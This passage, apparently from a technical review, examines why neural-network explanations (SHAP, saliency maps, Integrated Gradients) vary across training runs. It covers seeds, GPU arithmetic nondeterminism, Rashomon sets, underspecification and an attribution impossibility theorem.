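| Case 2, network A | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Case 2, network B | 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 |

In case 1, both networks rank words 2 and 4 above words 1 and 3. In case 2, they disagree about which pair of words matters more. Yet each word has the same two scores in both cases, so the means, the spreads and the SNR are identical. The formula used earlier to calculate rough similarities from the image SNRs can't distinguish the cases either, because it gives 0.87 for both.

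Bogaert and colleagues propose correlating each network's explanation with the mean explanation instead. In case 1, both correlations are 1. In case 2, they are 1 and −1, so their average of 0 reveals the disagreement.

They compute the mean from 90% of the networks and correlate it with the remaining 10%, repeating this until every network has been held out, so that no network is compared with a mean that includes it. The basic SNR doesn't hold networks out, so random error in the mean counts as signal. Correlations are also easier to interpret and have simple confidence intervals.

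Correlation also misses some differences between networks. Adding the same amount to every word's score in one network doesn't change that network's correlation with the mean. Bogaert and colleagues therefore recommend using correlation to compare models or settings, together with box plots that show how each word's score varies across networks.

They applied both to CamemBERT, comparing full fine-tuning with training only the small classifier on top. They reduced each explanation of a 51-word text to its seven highest-scoring words. Across 100 networks in which only the classifier was trained, just ten different words appeared in these explanations. Across 100 fully fine-tuned networks, most of the words in the text appeared.

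### Tables of numbers

Watson and colleagues' consistency scores suggest that retraining can considerably change explanations of tabular models, even though tabular data should be an easier case. It usually has fewer features, and each one is a named quantity such as weight or price.

Balfaqih and Arief (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a more familiar measure in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*. They trained several kinds of model, 100 times each, on 5,964 shipments of medical supplies to predict whether each shipment went by air or by land and sea. To limit computation, they used SHAP on only the first 20 runs of each model to find the five most important of 47 features.

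For the baseline neural network, the average Jaccard similarity between two top-five lists was 0.38, so two lists typically shared two or three features. Two methods that combine many decision trees scored 0.80 and 0.76, or a little over four shared features. The tree-based models were also more accurate, at about 87% compared with 83–85% for the neural networks.

Which model looks most stable depends on how much of the feature ranking is compared. Over all 47 features, logistic regression was the most stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.92, while the tree-based models averaged between 0.76 and 0.79. The tree-based models had consistent leading features, but the order of the many features that barely mattered varied.

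These figures overstate the effect of training randomness, because each repetition also used a new split of the data into training and test sets. In an experiment in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), the SHAP order of 37% of feature pairs was unstable across 50 models that differed in both seed and test set. The share fell to 23% when only the seed varied. If the same proportion held for the freight data, most of the instability would still come from training randomness, but it may not hold.

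### One cluster of explanations or several?

An average similarity doesn't show how the explanations are distributed. They could scatter around one typical explanation or fall into two groups, each with its own typical explanation.

*Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (Bensmail, 2026) describes EvoXplain, a method for telling these apart. The paper is a single-author preprint that was first released in 2025 and has been revised several times. Bensmail has filed a provisional patent on the method.

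EvoXplain trains a model many times and each time computes SHAP values for the same borderline cases, those to which a separate reference model gives a probability close to one half. It averages these values across the cases to get one explanation vector for each run. It then compares two runs by the cosine distance between their vectors, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity.

An algorithm called k-means then sorts the vectors into $k$ groups, for each $k$ from 2 to 8. The silhouette score rates each grouping. For a single vector, let $a$ be its average distance to the other members of its own group and $b$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. Its silhouette is

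$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

and the score for the grouping is the average over all vectors. A score near 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and a score near 0 means that they run into each other. EvoXplain selects the $k$ with the highest score, but reports a single cluster if no score reaches 0.15.

The February 2026 version of the preprint applied this to neural networks on two standard datasets. On Adult Income, census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, Bensmail trained 200 networks on each of five splits of the data. The networks were about 85.3% accurate, and their explanations formed two clusters, with silhouette scores between 0.41 and 0.57.

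That version reports the entropy of the clusters but not their sizes. Entropy measures how evenly the runs divide, and it equals 1 when two clusters are the same size. The values of 0.925 to 0.977 imply splits between about 34:66 and 41:59, so a single training run had at least a one-in-three chance of falling in the smaller cluster.

On Breast Cancer, a dataset of tumour measurements, the networks' explanations formed one cluster. The February version doesn't report the number of runs or the accuracy for these networks, so the contrast with Adult Income is hard to assess.

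A later experiment in the same project gives reason to doubt both cluster counts. Bensmail trained logistic regressions to distinguish tumours from normal tissue by gene activity, and varied how strongly training penalised large weights. The explanations changed gradually as the penalty changed, but k-means still divided the SHAP vectors into three groups with an average silhouette score of 0.665, higher than any score on Adult Income. Scores for four and five groups were almost as high, and Bensmail concluded that the algorithm was dividing a continuous path. The Adult Income networks might form two separate groups, but their silhouette scores alone aren't enough to establish that.

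A single cluster is also ambiguous. EvoXplain reports one cluster when it finds no good way to divide the explanations, either because they all agree or because they point in all directions. To distinguish these cases, the later version scales every explanation to length 1 and measures the length of their average, which is near 1 if the explanations agree and near 0 if they cancel out.

Even a real split between explanations may not matter for predictions. When Bensmail trained deep networks on the gene data with different seeds, most explanations pointed the same way and a minority pointed the opposite way. SHAP explained the raw score of one class, but when a network has a separate score for each class, its prediction depends on the difference between the scores. A gene can lower both scores and still make a tumour diagnosis more likely if it lowers the other class's score more. Some of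 the reversed explanations may therefore come from networks that use the genes in much the same way as the rest.

### Why the shape of the variation matters

In the toy tumour case with runs split evenly between the weights $(0.7, 0.3)$ and $(0.3, 0.7)$, the average of $(0.5, 0.5)$ describes none of the networks. If the weights instead formed a bell curve around $(0.5, 0.5)$ with the same standard deviation, the mean and SNR would be unchanged, but the average would be close to the weights of many of the networks.

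When explanations scatter around one centre, reporting their average and spread makes sense, and more training runs will make the average more precise. When they split into two groups, more runs will only improve the estimate of each group's size. A researcher should then report both explanations with their shares and try to find out what separates the groups. An auditor of one deployed network needs to know which group that network belongs to.

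The explanations may also have too little in common for an average to represent them. Bensmail reconstructed a published procedure for finding genes linked to a disease and refitted its model on 20 resamples of the patients. Averaging the explanations produced a list of 50 top genes, as it would have however much the models disagreed. Even the closest model had only 23 of those genes in its own top 50, and no gene on the list appeared in the top 50 of all 20 models. The patients varied as well as the models, so this doesn't measure training randomness, but a list averaged over seeds could be just as unrepresentative.

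The Bogaert group has not yet tested whether explanations of text models form clusters. In the example, two networks favoured punctuation and one favoured political nouns, which hints at clusters, but three networks are far too few to tell.

### How far images, text and tables can be compared

The text and image results are the most comparable, because both estimate how similar the explanations from two training runs are. The correlations for CamemBERT were 0.15 and 0.42, and the rough similarities for ResNet18 were 0.26 with input gradients and 0.33 with Integrated Gradients. By this standard, the text explanations were about as unstable as gradient-based saliency maps. The text networks were less free to diverge because they all started from the same pretrained model, but their figures cover only two short passages and a different explanation method.

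Grad-CAM's 0.85 doesn't belong in this comparison, because its scores are never negative, which raises cosine similarity but not correlation. Bogaert and colleagues suggest that image explanations may be more stable than text explanations because neighbouring pixels resemble each other more than neighbouring words do. The results for input gradients don't support this idea, though the similarity between neighbouring pixels may partly explain why coarse maps do better.

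Watson and colleagues' consistency score is the only measure applied to both images and tables. Their chest X-ray networks scored about 0.33 in one study and 0.18 in another, both within the range of 0.024 to 0.586 for tabular tasks. The explanation methods differed, but the choice of task mattered more than whether the data were images or tables.

The overlap figures for text and tables are similar too. The Jaccard distance of 40–60% for text is a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and the freight network's similarity was 0.38, although the text figure compares the top fifth of the words in a text and the freight figure compares the top five of 47 columns. None of this suggests that neural networks have more stable explanations on tables than on text or images. The kind of model seems to matter more than the kind of data, since logistic regression on the French articles gave the same explanation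 every time and tree-based models on the freight data kept most of their top features.

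## Which source of randomness changes the explanation, and does fixing the seed help?

Most of the experiments so far changed several things at once between training runs. Someone who wants to get the same saliency map twice could try to keep everything the same by fixing the seed. The software draws the initial weights, the order of the examples and the dropout pattern from a random number generator, which always produces the same numbers when it starts from the same seed. So if the pathologist's laboratory runs its script twice with seed 0, it should get the same network and the same map.

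Often it doesn't, because the seed has no control over the order in which the hardware adds numbers together.

### Why runs with the same seed diverge

A computer keeps a limited number of significant digits and rounds after each operation, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the sum. For example, suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it gets 100.4, rounds this to 100, adds the second 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

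Real machines keep more digits, but the order of addition still matters. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) uses 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 as an example. In the common 32-bit format, adding them in that order gives about 0.200000003, while 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.1 gives about 0.200000018.

A single processor that works through a list always adds in the same order. Most neural networks train on graphics processors (GPUs), which split a long sum among thousands of threads that run at the same time. In some operations, each thread adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, and small delays in reading memory can change the order in which threads finish. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues, 2024) compares this to shuffling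 the list before adding it up. In its test, shuffling a million numbers in a precise 64-bit format changed the total only around the thirteenth decimal place.

Training can turn such a tiny difference into a large one, because every step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. A ReLU unit passes a gradient back to earlier layers only if its input is above zero, so a rounding error in an input near zero can decide whether some weights move at all in that step. *Reproducible by Seed?* (Conde, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single bit of the initial weights led to a vastly different final network.

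### How much of the variation comes from the hardware?

Shanmugavelu and colleagues trained 1,000 copies of a small graph network, a design for data in which items are linked to each other. The networks sorted 2,708 scientific publications into seven classes, using their contents and the citations between them. The runs differed only in the order in which one operation added numbers. All 1,000 networks ended up with different weights, although their losses were similar. Switching to a version of the operation that always adds in the same order removed the differences, but increased training time from 0.18 to 0.48 seconds.

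The networks trained for only ten passes through the data, and their outputs differed by only about four parts in a million on average. Saliency maps from networks this similar would probably look identical to a reader.

Longer training seems to make the differences much larger. Morin and Willetts (2020), in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, trained a 50-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes, 50 times with the same seeds and 50 times with different seeds. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.020 with the same seeds and 0.027 with different ones.

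Morin and Willetts conclude that the hardware accounts for 74% of the standard deviation and dominates the other sources. But shares should be calculated from variances, because only variances add across independent sources. Squaring the 74% gives the hardware about 55% of the variance, which makes it roughly as important as the seeds. With 50 runs in each group, and assuming that the accuracies follow a bell curve, the hardware's share could plausibly be between about 30% and 95%.

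These results also come from 2020 software. PyTorch, a major neural network library, has since added settings that force a fixed order of addition, though Shanmugavelu and colleagues found its documentation unreliable. One operation that was supposed to have a deterministic version produced an error when they requested it.

Deterministic settings also make results repeatable only on the same type of GPU. Different types divide a sum into different pieces, so they can get different totals even if each always adds in the same order. Srivastava and colleagues used the same seed, software version and deterministic settings on three types of NVIDIA GPU, and the training runs still diverged from one another.

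Training results can be made to match exactly on two different machines. The first machine calculates with extra digits, rounds at regular points, and records which way it rounded whenever the second might round differently. The second machine then copies those decisions. This worked for an image network with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million. The method was meant to let an auditor check that a company had trained a model as promised, but another laboratory could use the same record to recreate a network in order to explain it.

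None of these hardware experiments computed an explanation, so they don't show how much the order of addition changes a saliency map. Morin and Willetts' design could be used to measure this. A researcher would train one group of networks with every seed fixed and ordinary GPU arithmetic, train another with varied seeds, and compare how much the maps vary within each group.

### Initial weights, batch order and dropout

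The sources of randomness that a seed controls are easier to separate. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks, varying only the initial weights, only the order of the training examples, only the dropout pattern, or all three. They repeated this for five datasets and four batch sizes (the number of examples the network processes before each update), for a total of 8,000 networks.

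The experiments used a plain network with two hidden layers for the three tabular datasets, which were sound measurements of spoken letters, handwritten digits on a grid of 64 pixels, and artificial waveforms. They used a 20-layer convolutional network for the two image datasets, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10.

They explained the predictions with input gradients, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation. To compare two networks, they took the $k$ highest-scoring features from each, written $I_k$ and $I'_k$, and computed the fraction in common:

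$$S_k = \frac{|I_k \cap I'_k|}{k}.$$

The lists covered the top 5%, 10%, 20% or 25% of features. Apicella and colleagues compared only networks that had close to the best accuracy in the pool and predicted the same class for the input, so the differences in the explanations don't come from differences in the predicted class.

On the tabular datasets, explanations generally overlapped least when the initial weights varied, and were more consistent when only the order of the examples or only dropout varied. This pattern broadly held for all four attribution methods and all four list lengths. On the image datasets, the effects of the sources differed much less. Apicella and colleagues plot the overlaps but don't tabulate them, so their result is more useful as a ranking than as a measure of how much each source matters.

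It isn't clear why images should be different. Apicella and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks may learn similar visual features regardless of initialization, but they note that they changed the type of network along with the type of data. The digits dataset makes the type of network a plausible explanation, because it consists of tiny images that the researchers treated as tabular data.

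They also suggest that long lists make accidental agreement more likely on images, where the top 10% can include about 307 values. If this means the average overlap, it is wrong, because two random selections of 10% of the features share 10% of their members on average, whether there are 21 features or 3,072.

Setting a stricter accuracy requirement didn't help much either. On the image datasets, the overlap barely changed when Apicella and colleagues varied how close the other networks' accuracy had to be to the best network's. This matches Bogaert and colleagues' result for CamemBERT.

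### Why fixing one source may change little

The accuracy results from Apicella and colleagues suggest that the sources of randomness don't each add a separate share of the variation. If so, ranking the sources and fixing the largest won't work well. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy, in percentage points, for networks trained with a batch size of 32.

| What varied | Spoken letters | Digits | Waveforms | CIFAR-10 | FashionMNIST |
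|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Order of examples | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Dropout | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| All three | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

For spoken letters, the variances from the three separate sources add up to 4.8, but varying all three together produced a variance of only about 2.3, no more than varying the initial weights alone.

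For example, suppose a network relies on the darkness of the nuclei if two coins match and on how tightly the cells are packed if they don't. Flipping just one coin again, whichever it is, changes the explanation half the time, and so does flipping both. Each coin therefore seems responsible for all the variation, but fixing only one of them doesn't reduce it.

Training isn't this extreme, but it is similar in that any small disturbance can send it down a different path. Hardware arithmetic may also have contributed to the spread in every pool, in which case the sum includes it three times. For the same reason, the 55% hardware share calculated from Morin and Willetts' results doesn't mean that deterministic arithmetic would remove 55% of the variance.

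Saliency maps behave similarly. Woerl and colleagues trained one group of ResNet18 networks from different initial weights and another from identical ones, and compared their input gradients. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) rose from 0.694 with different initial weights to 0.830 with identical ones. By the formula used earlier, the expected similarity of two maps rises from about 0.33 to 0.41.

When the initial weights were fixed, the share of a map's squared size that changed from run to run fell from about 67% to 59%, so fixing them removed only about an eighth of the variation. Some of the remaining variation was visible in which features the maps highlighted, not just as speckle. The networks with fixed initial weights still saw the examples in different orders, and may also have added numbers in different orders.

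Fine-tuning gives a similar picture. Bogaert and colleagues' CamemBERT explanations differed widely even though every run started from the same pretrained weights.

Apicella and colleagues' design is limited because they used only seed 0 for the sources of randomness they held fixed. All the networks with varied example orders therefore started from the same initial weights. Networks with other initial weights might have been more or less sensitive to the order of the examples. Repeating the experiment from several sets of initial weights would show whether the ranking of the sources depends on seed 0.

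### When the explanation method is the noisier part

Common versions of SHAP fill in absent features with values from a background sample of other rows in the dataset. A different background sample gives somewhat different attributions, even if the network is the same.

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) separated this explainer randomness from training randomness by using two seeds, one for training and one for the choice of background. They varied each seed five times while holding the other fixed, on four tabular datasets and with five kinds of model, two of them neural networks.

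Whether training or explainer randomness was larger depended on the dataset. Training randomness was generally larger on Diabetes, with 392 patients, and German Credit, with 988 borrowers. Explainer randomness was larger on the two datasets with about 45,000 rows each, an income dataset and a dataset of borrowers called Give Me Some Credit.

A likely reason is that retrained models differ less when there is more data, while the background stays at 100 rows however large the dataset is. Hwang and colleagues say their results are consistent with models varying more when data is scarce, but they don't claim to have shown that dataset size is the cause. The datasets also differ in other ways. On Give Me Some Credit, many features have small attributions, so a slight change may reorder them.

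The explainer itself can change the explanation substantially. For a transformer trained on Give Me Some Credit, changing only the background changed the set of three most important features in 49% of comparisons and the most important feature in 43%. On German Credit and Diabetes, the most important feature changed in only 4% and 6% of comparisons.

Some individual cases are much worse than the average. On the German Credit dataset, the transformer gave one applicant a 94% probability of being a bad credit risk. Hwang and colleagues explained this prediction five times without changing the model, and no feature appeared in the top three more than three times. Two of the explanations shared no top-three features. If a bank had to tell this applicant the main reasons for refusing a loan, the reasons would depend on which run it used.

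Explainer randomness is easier to reduce. On Give Me Some Credit, the top three changed in 49% of comparisons with 100 background rows, but in only 19% with 1,600. On Diabetes, using every training row as background reduced the figure to about zero. However, larger backgrounds take more computing time, and even with 100 rows, one set of explanations for 9,000 borrowers took about 24 hours on a single GPU.

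Another option, which takes less computation, is to summarise the dataset with 100 representative points and use those as the background. Repeated runs then agree much better with each other, but their explanations usually differ from the one SHAP gives when it uses all the training data. On Give Me Some Credit, between 78% and 90% of them had a different top three. This isn't simply an error, because changing the background changes what SHAP measures, but stability alone is a poor reason to choose a background.

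Hwang and colleagues could not fully separate the two sources, because SHAP also samples which combinations of features to test, and setting a seed did not fully control that sampling. This matters most for German Credit, whose 16 features have 65,536 combinations, of which SHAP tested up to 1,024. Some of the variation attributed to training on that dataset may come from SHAP's sampling. The other three datasets have ten features or fewer, so SHAP could test every combination.

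They also didn't run every training seed with every background seed, so they can't tell whether some trained models are more sensitive to the background than others.

### When the output itself varies

An ordinary image classifier has little randomness at inference. When Shanmugavelu and colleagues varied the order of addition in a trained graph network only at inference, its outputs changed by less than three parts in a million on average. A change that small could alter a prediction only if the top classes were nearly tied.

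In models that generate text or images, small changes build up within a single output. Many of these models produce one piece at a time and base each new piece on the earlier ones. If two candidates for the next piece are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after that point may differ.

Conde and colleagues tested six models that generate pictures from written descriptions. They fixed the description and the seed, then generated each picture once on its own and once in a batch with other requests, as commercial services usually do to save time. With Janus-Pro-7B, which builds an image piece by piece, the structural similarity between the two versions was only 0.26, where 1 means identical. It was 0.23 even when the model always chose the most probable next piece, which removes deliberate randomness. Other models' pictures changed much less,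 and one model's didn't change at all in two of the three number formats tested.

Repeating a run with the same batch reproduced the picture to the last bit, so the variation is deterministic for someone who controls the whole system. But a customer of an online service doesn't choose which other requests share the batch, so they can't predict the output even with a fixed seed. Conde and colleagues note that language models have the same problem, and that several recent systems solve it by making the order of addition independent of the batch.

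Suppose the laboratory replaces its classifier with a model that writes a short report on each slide. In 60% of its reports on one slide, the model writes that the patient will probably respond to the drug, and in the other 40%, that she probably won't. An explanation can be about the report the doctor received or about the model's tendency to write one kind of report over the other.

For a single report, a natural score to explain is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what it wrote. Let $p$ be the probability of a favourable report, and suppose that $p$ rises at a rate of 0.3 as the band of cells at the tumour's edge gets darker. The input gradient for the band is then

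$$\frac{0.3}{0.6} = 0.5 \ \text{ for a favourable report}, \qquad \frac{-0.3}{0.4} = -0.75 \ \text{ for an unfavourable one.}$$

Both explanations are correct, and they have opposite signs because a darker band makes one report more likely and the other less likely. But neither explains why the doctor received this report instead of the other. The slide was the same in both cases, so the random draw determined which report the doctor received.

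Averaging over many reports doesn't recover the model's tendency either. Weighted by how often each report occurs, the average is $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times (-0.75) = 0$, so a reader would conclude that the model ignores the slide. The average of these gradients is zero for every feature because the probabilities of all possible outputs always sum to 1, so whatever a feature adds to some of them it must take away from others.

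We can avoid this problem by choosing a number that describes the whole distribution and explaining that number. Here, the gradient of $p$ itself is 0.3, which correctly shows that a darker band makes a favourable report more likely. A patient asking about her own report may want the first kind of explanation, but a hospital deciding whether to use the model needs the second.

### What a fixed seed is good for

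A fixed seed makes training repeatable if the arithmetic is deterministic and the software and type of GPU stay the same. This helps researchers find programming errors and lets others check a published result. Apicella and colleagues recommend recording the random state separately for initial weights, example order and dropout, along with the hardware and software, because one general seed may not be enough to recreate a run.

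But a repeatable explanation may not be typical. In the toy tumour case, suppose seed 0 leads to the weights $(0.7, 0.3)$. The laboratory could repeat the run a thousand times and find each time that the darkness of the nuclei matters more than how tightly the cells are packed. With half of the other seeds, it would have found the opposite. The thousand runs repeat a single random draw, so they provide no more evidence about the training procedure than the first run did.

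A fixed seed can make a result look more reliable than it is. In Watson and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment, some seeds gave maps far closer to a radiologist's gaze than others did. A researcher could try ten seeds, publish only the one with the most convincing maps, and share code that reproduces those maps exactly without disclosing the other nine seeds.

Fixing the seed also may not keep the map the same when the dataset changes. If the laboratory adds one slide, seed 0 will shuffle the slides into a different order, and that alone may change the map the new network gives.

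An auditor can explain one deployed network from a saved copy of its weights, without repeating its training.

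## Why can equally accurate networks have different explanations?

Usually many different functions fit the data about equally well, and random events during training determine which one the network learns. These functions can have different saliency maps. If only one function fit the data well, every run would end with that function and so with the same saliency map, regardless of the seed.

The statistician Breiman (2001) named this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which witnesses to a death agree on the facts but tell very different stories about what happened. His simplest example is choosing five variables out of 30 for a linear regression. There are about 140,000 ways to do this, and usually many of them have an error within 1% of the lowest. He gives three possible equations whose errors are that close. Together they use 14 variables, and only one variable appears in more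 than one equation, with a coefficient of −0.6 in one and −13.2 in the other.

Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data with three input variables, drawing new initial weights each time. The runs ended in 32 distinct minima, which are sets of weights that no small adjustment improves. All 32 had about the same test error, but each gave a different picture of the data.

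This also matters for claims about the world, because a researcher can't determine which of many different, equally good models generated the data (Rudin, 2025, *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*).

### The Rashomon set

The Rashomon set makes "about equally good" precise. Let $\mathcal F$ be a class of models, such as all networks of one design, and let $L(f)$ be the loss of model $f$ on examples held back from training. With $L^*$ as the lowest loss in the class, the Rashomon set at tolerance $\epsilon$ is

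$$\mathcal R_\epsilon = \{\, f \in \mathcal F : L(f) \le L^* + \epsilon \,\}.$$

The researcher chooses $\epsilon$. Someone who treats networks within one percentage point of the best accuracy as equally good sets it to 0.01.

Nobody can list every member of this set for a neural network. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato, 2026) describes the most common substitute, which is to train networks from different initial weights, discard those that perform too poorly, and continue until enough remain. Apicella and colleagues call the result an empirical Rashomon set and emphasise that it contains only models the training procedure can reach.

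A large Rashomon set doesn't guarantee unstable explanations. Bogaert and colleagues' logistic regression always reached the same solution, and therefore the same explanation, no matter how many other solutions would have been nearly as good.

The number of models in the set also doesn't show how much they differ. On tabular data, Apicella and colleagues usually got the smallest empirical sets when they varied the initial weights, because accuracy then varied more and fewer networks came close to the best. But the networks in these small sets often disagreed more in their predictions than those in the larger sets, and their attributions generally overlapped less.

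### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues focus on the training procedure instead of the class of models. They define a pipeline as the full procedure for training and validating a predictor, and call a pipeline underspecified when it can return many distinct predictors that do equally well on the test data.

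The research summarised in Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* focused mainly on predictors that fail unexpectedly in use. Some failures have familiar causes, such as badly chosen training data, but the summary notes that behaviour can still vary between training runs after developers have dealt with those causes. Developers often treat the predictors as interchangeable because their test scores match, but the test data may not include the situations where the predictors behave differently.

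Two equally accurate networks can have different explanations because a test score depends on a network's outputs for images like those in the dataset, while an attribution depends on its outputs for altered images, such as a slide with a grey square over some of the tissue. If no slide in the dataset looks like that, the networks can respond to the altered slide very differently without either losing accuracy.

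### Two measurements that almost always agree

In the toy tumour case, the darkness of the nuclei ($x_1$) and how tightly the cells are packed ($x_2$) were equal in every slide. Real measurements are rarely identical. Suppose instead that each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, that their correlation $\rho$ is 0.99, and that the correct response score is $y = x_1 + x_2$. Consider the models

$$f_w(x) = 2w\,x_1 + 2(1-w)\,x_2.$$

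The correct model has $w = 0.5$. For any other $w$, the error on a slide is $f_w - y = (2w-1)(x_1 - x_2)$. The variance of $x_1 - x_2$ is $2(1-\rho)$, so the average squared error is

$$(2w-1)^2 \cdot 2(1-\rho).$$

At $w = 0.9$ the error is $0.64 \times 0.02 = 0.0128$, about 0.3% of the variance of $y$, which is 3.98. The error is exactly the same at $w = 0.1$. But the input gradients are $(1.8, 0.2)$ at $w = 0.9$ and $(0.2, 1.8)$ at $w = 0.1$, so the first model relies nine times as much on the nuclei as on the packing, and the reverse is true of the second.

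No test set can distinguish these two models by their average squared error, but a large enough one can distinguish either of them from the correct model. If the measured response also contains random noise with a tenth of the variance of $y$, the laboratory would need roughly 500 test slides for the difference in error to reach two standard errors.

The table shows how much the correlation affects the range of gradients for $x_1$. The last column gives this range among the models $f_w$ whose error is at most 1% of the variance of $y$.

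| Correlation | Error of the model with weights (1.8, 0.2), as a share of the variance of $y$ | Gradients for $x_1$ within a 1% tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 0.90 to 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 21% | 0.83 to 1.17 |
| 0.9 | 3.4% | 0.56 to 1.44 |
| 0.99 | 0.3% | −0.41 to 2.41 |

When the measurements are uncorrelated, any accurate model in this family has nearly the correct gradients. At a correlation of 0.99, accurate models can even have negative gradients. For example, a model with weights of −0.41 and 2.41 is almost perfectly accurate, but its negative gradient would suggest that darker nuclei lower the response score.

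### Why training leaves the starting difference in place

An accurate model with lopsided weights would do little harm if training never produced one. To see whether it does, let gradient descent adjust the two weights $a_1$ and $a_2$ freely. What matters is how far their sum is from the correct value, $s = a_1 + a_2 - 2$, and how far apart they are, $d = a_1 - a_2$. Half the average squared error is then

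$$\tfrac14\big[(1+\rho)\,s^2 + (1-\rho)\,d^2\big],$$

and a gradient descent step of size $\eta$ changes the two quantities separately:

$$s \leftarrow (1 - 1.99\,\eta)\,s, \qquad d \leftarrow (1 - 0.01\,\eta)\,d.$$

Gradient descent therefore corrects the difference about 199 times more slowly than the sum. With $\eta = 0.1$, the error in the sum falls below a thousandth of its starting value after 32 steps, while the difference shrinks by only 3%. Halving the difference takes about 700 steps. Most people would stop training long before that, because the training error would be almost flat.

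A run that starts from the weights $(1.6, 0)$ reaches about $(1.77, 0.23)$ after 32 steps, and one that starts from $(0, 1.6)$ reaches about $(0.23, 1.77)$. With smaller initial weights, such as $(0.02, 0.01)$, both weights would end up very close to 1, so the attributions would hardly vary between runs. Their order would still depend on which weight started higher, so a measure based only on rankings would show serious instability even though the attributions barely changed.

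Common training settings can also remove the difference. For example, weight decay pulls all weights towards zero. At a strength of 0.1, it would shrink the difference eleven times faster, but it would also make the sum slightly too small.

In this example, the error has only one minimum, so sufficiently long training always ends at equal weights. This fits Woerl and colleagues' explanation for the slight variation among their convex networks. Deep networks have many minima, as even Breiman's small network did, and longer training doesn't necessarily move a network from one to another.

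### The attribution impossibility theorem

Someone could still hope to find one ranking of the two measurements that is right for every good model. *The Attribution Impossibility* proves that this can't be done. The theorem uses three properties of a ranking:

- It is faithful to a model if it never puts one feature above another when the model's attributions have the opposite order.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
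- It is complete if, for every pair of features, it puts one above the other.

The theorem is that if two models rank features $j$ and $k$ in opposite orders, no single ranking can be stable, complete and faithful to both models.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose model $f$ has the higher attribution for $j$, model $f'$ has the higher attribution for $k$, and some ranking is faithful, stable and complete. Because the ranking is complete, it puts either $j$ above $k$ or $k$ above $j$. Because it is stable, it gives the same order for both models. But putting $j$ above $k$ is unfaithful to $f'$, and putting $k$ above $j$ is unfaithful to $f$, so no ranking can have all three properties.

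The definition of faithfulness here is slightly weaker than the preprint's, which requires the ranking to reproduce every difference in the model's attributions. Under the preprint's definition, a stable ranking would have to put $j$ above $k$ and $k$ above $j$, so stability and faithfulness would conflict even without completeness. Under the weaker definition, any two of the three properties are compatible. Without stability, each model can have its own ranking. Without faithfulness, everyone can use one fixed ranking that is wrong for some models. Without completeness, the ranking can leave $j$ and $k$ undecided, which is the idea behind some remedies that average over many models.

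The proof requires only two models that disagree, such as those with weights $(1.8, 0.2)$ and $(0.2, 1.8)$. It makes no assumptions about correlation, linear models or training.

The preprint also gives a simple argument for why such pairs should be common. It applies when swapping two features throughout the data would leave the data's statistical pattern unchanged, as in the example. If a network relies more on one of these features, swapping the connections that lead from them into the network produces a new network with the same expected loss and the opposite order. If training also treats the two features alike and exact ties never occur, each order is equally likely, so two runs disagree half the time.

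### Claims that need more than the proof

Three independent researchers wrote the preprint, and it has not been peer reviewed. This matters little for the theorem, because a reader can check every step, but it matters more for the preprint's other claims, which depend on experiments and further assumptions.

The best known of these comes from a survey of 77 public datasets. For each dataset, the researchers trained 20 models with XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees one after another, and ranked the features by their average SHAP values. They counted a dataset as unstable if at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 was ranked in one order in at least three of the 20 models and in the opposite order in the rest. By this rule, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable.

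The preprint calls 68% a conservative lower bound, because 20 models can easily miss a pair whose order changes only slightly more than 10% of the time. But the rule can also count a dataset as unstable by chance. A pair whose order changes in 5% of models has a 7.5% chance of meeting the rule. If ten such pairs vary independently, there is a 54% chance that at least one meets it. Datasets with many features have hundreds or thousands of pairs, which may partly explain why 93% of the datasets with 20 or more features were unstable, compared with 35% of those with fewer.

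The survey is also weak evidence about neural networks, because XGBoost has no random initial weights. In this setup, the variation came from training each tree on a random selection of rows and columns. In another experiment without this random selection, all 50 models gave identical rankings.

The researchers tested neural networks on one dataset, 30 measurements of breast tumours. Among 20 networks, 87% of the feature pairs changed order more than 10% of the time, compared with 37% for XGBoost. The explainer caused little of this, since only 11% of pairs changed that often when the researchers explained a single network 20 times. But the test data again varied with the seed, so training randomness alone would probably produce a figure below 87%. Correlation between features can't account for the whole 87% either, because only about 69% of the pairs consist of correlated features under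 the preprint's grouping.

Some of the preprint's formulas fit the experiments poorly. Its basic formula for XGBoost-style models predicts that at a correlation of 0.95, a model uses one of two equivalent features about ten times as often as the other. In the preprint's simulations, the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.6, depending on tree depth. A corrected formula is more accurate for the shallowest trees.

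The researchers checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical argument. Logical errors are therefore unlikely, but Lean can't check whether the assumptions behind the formulas hold for real models.

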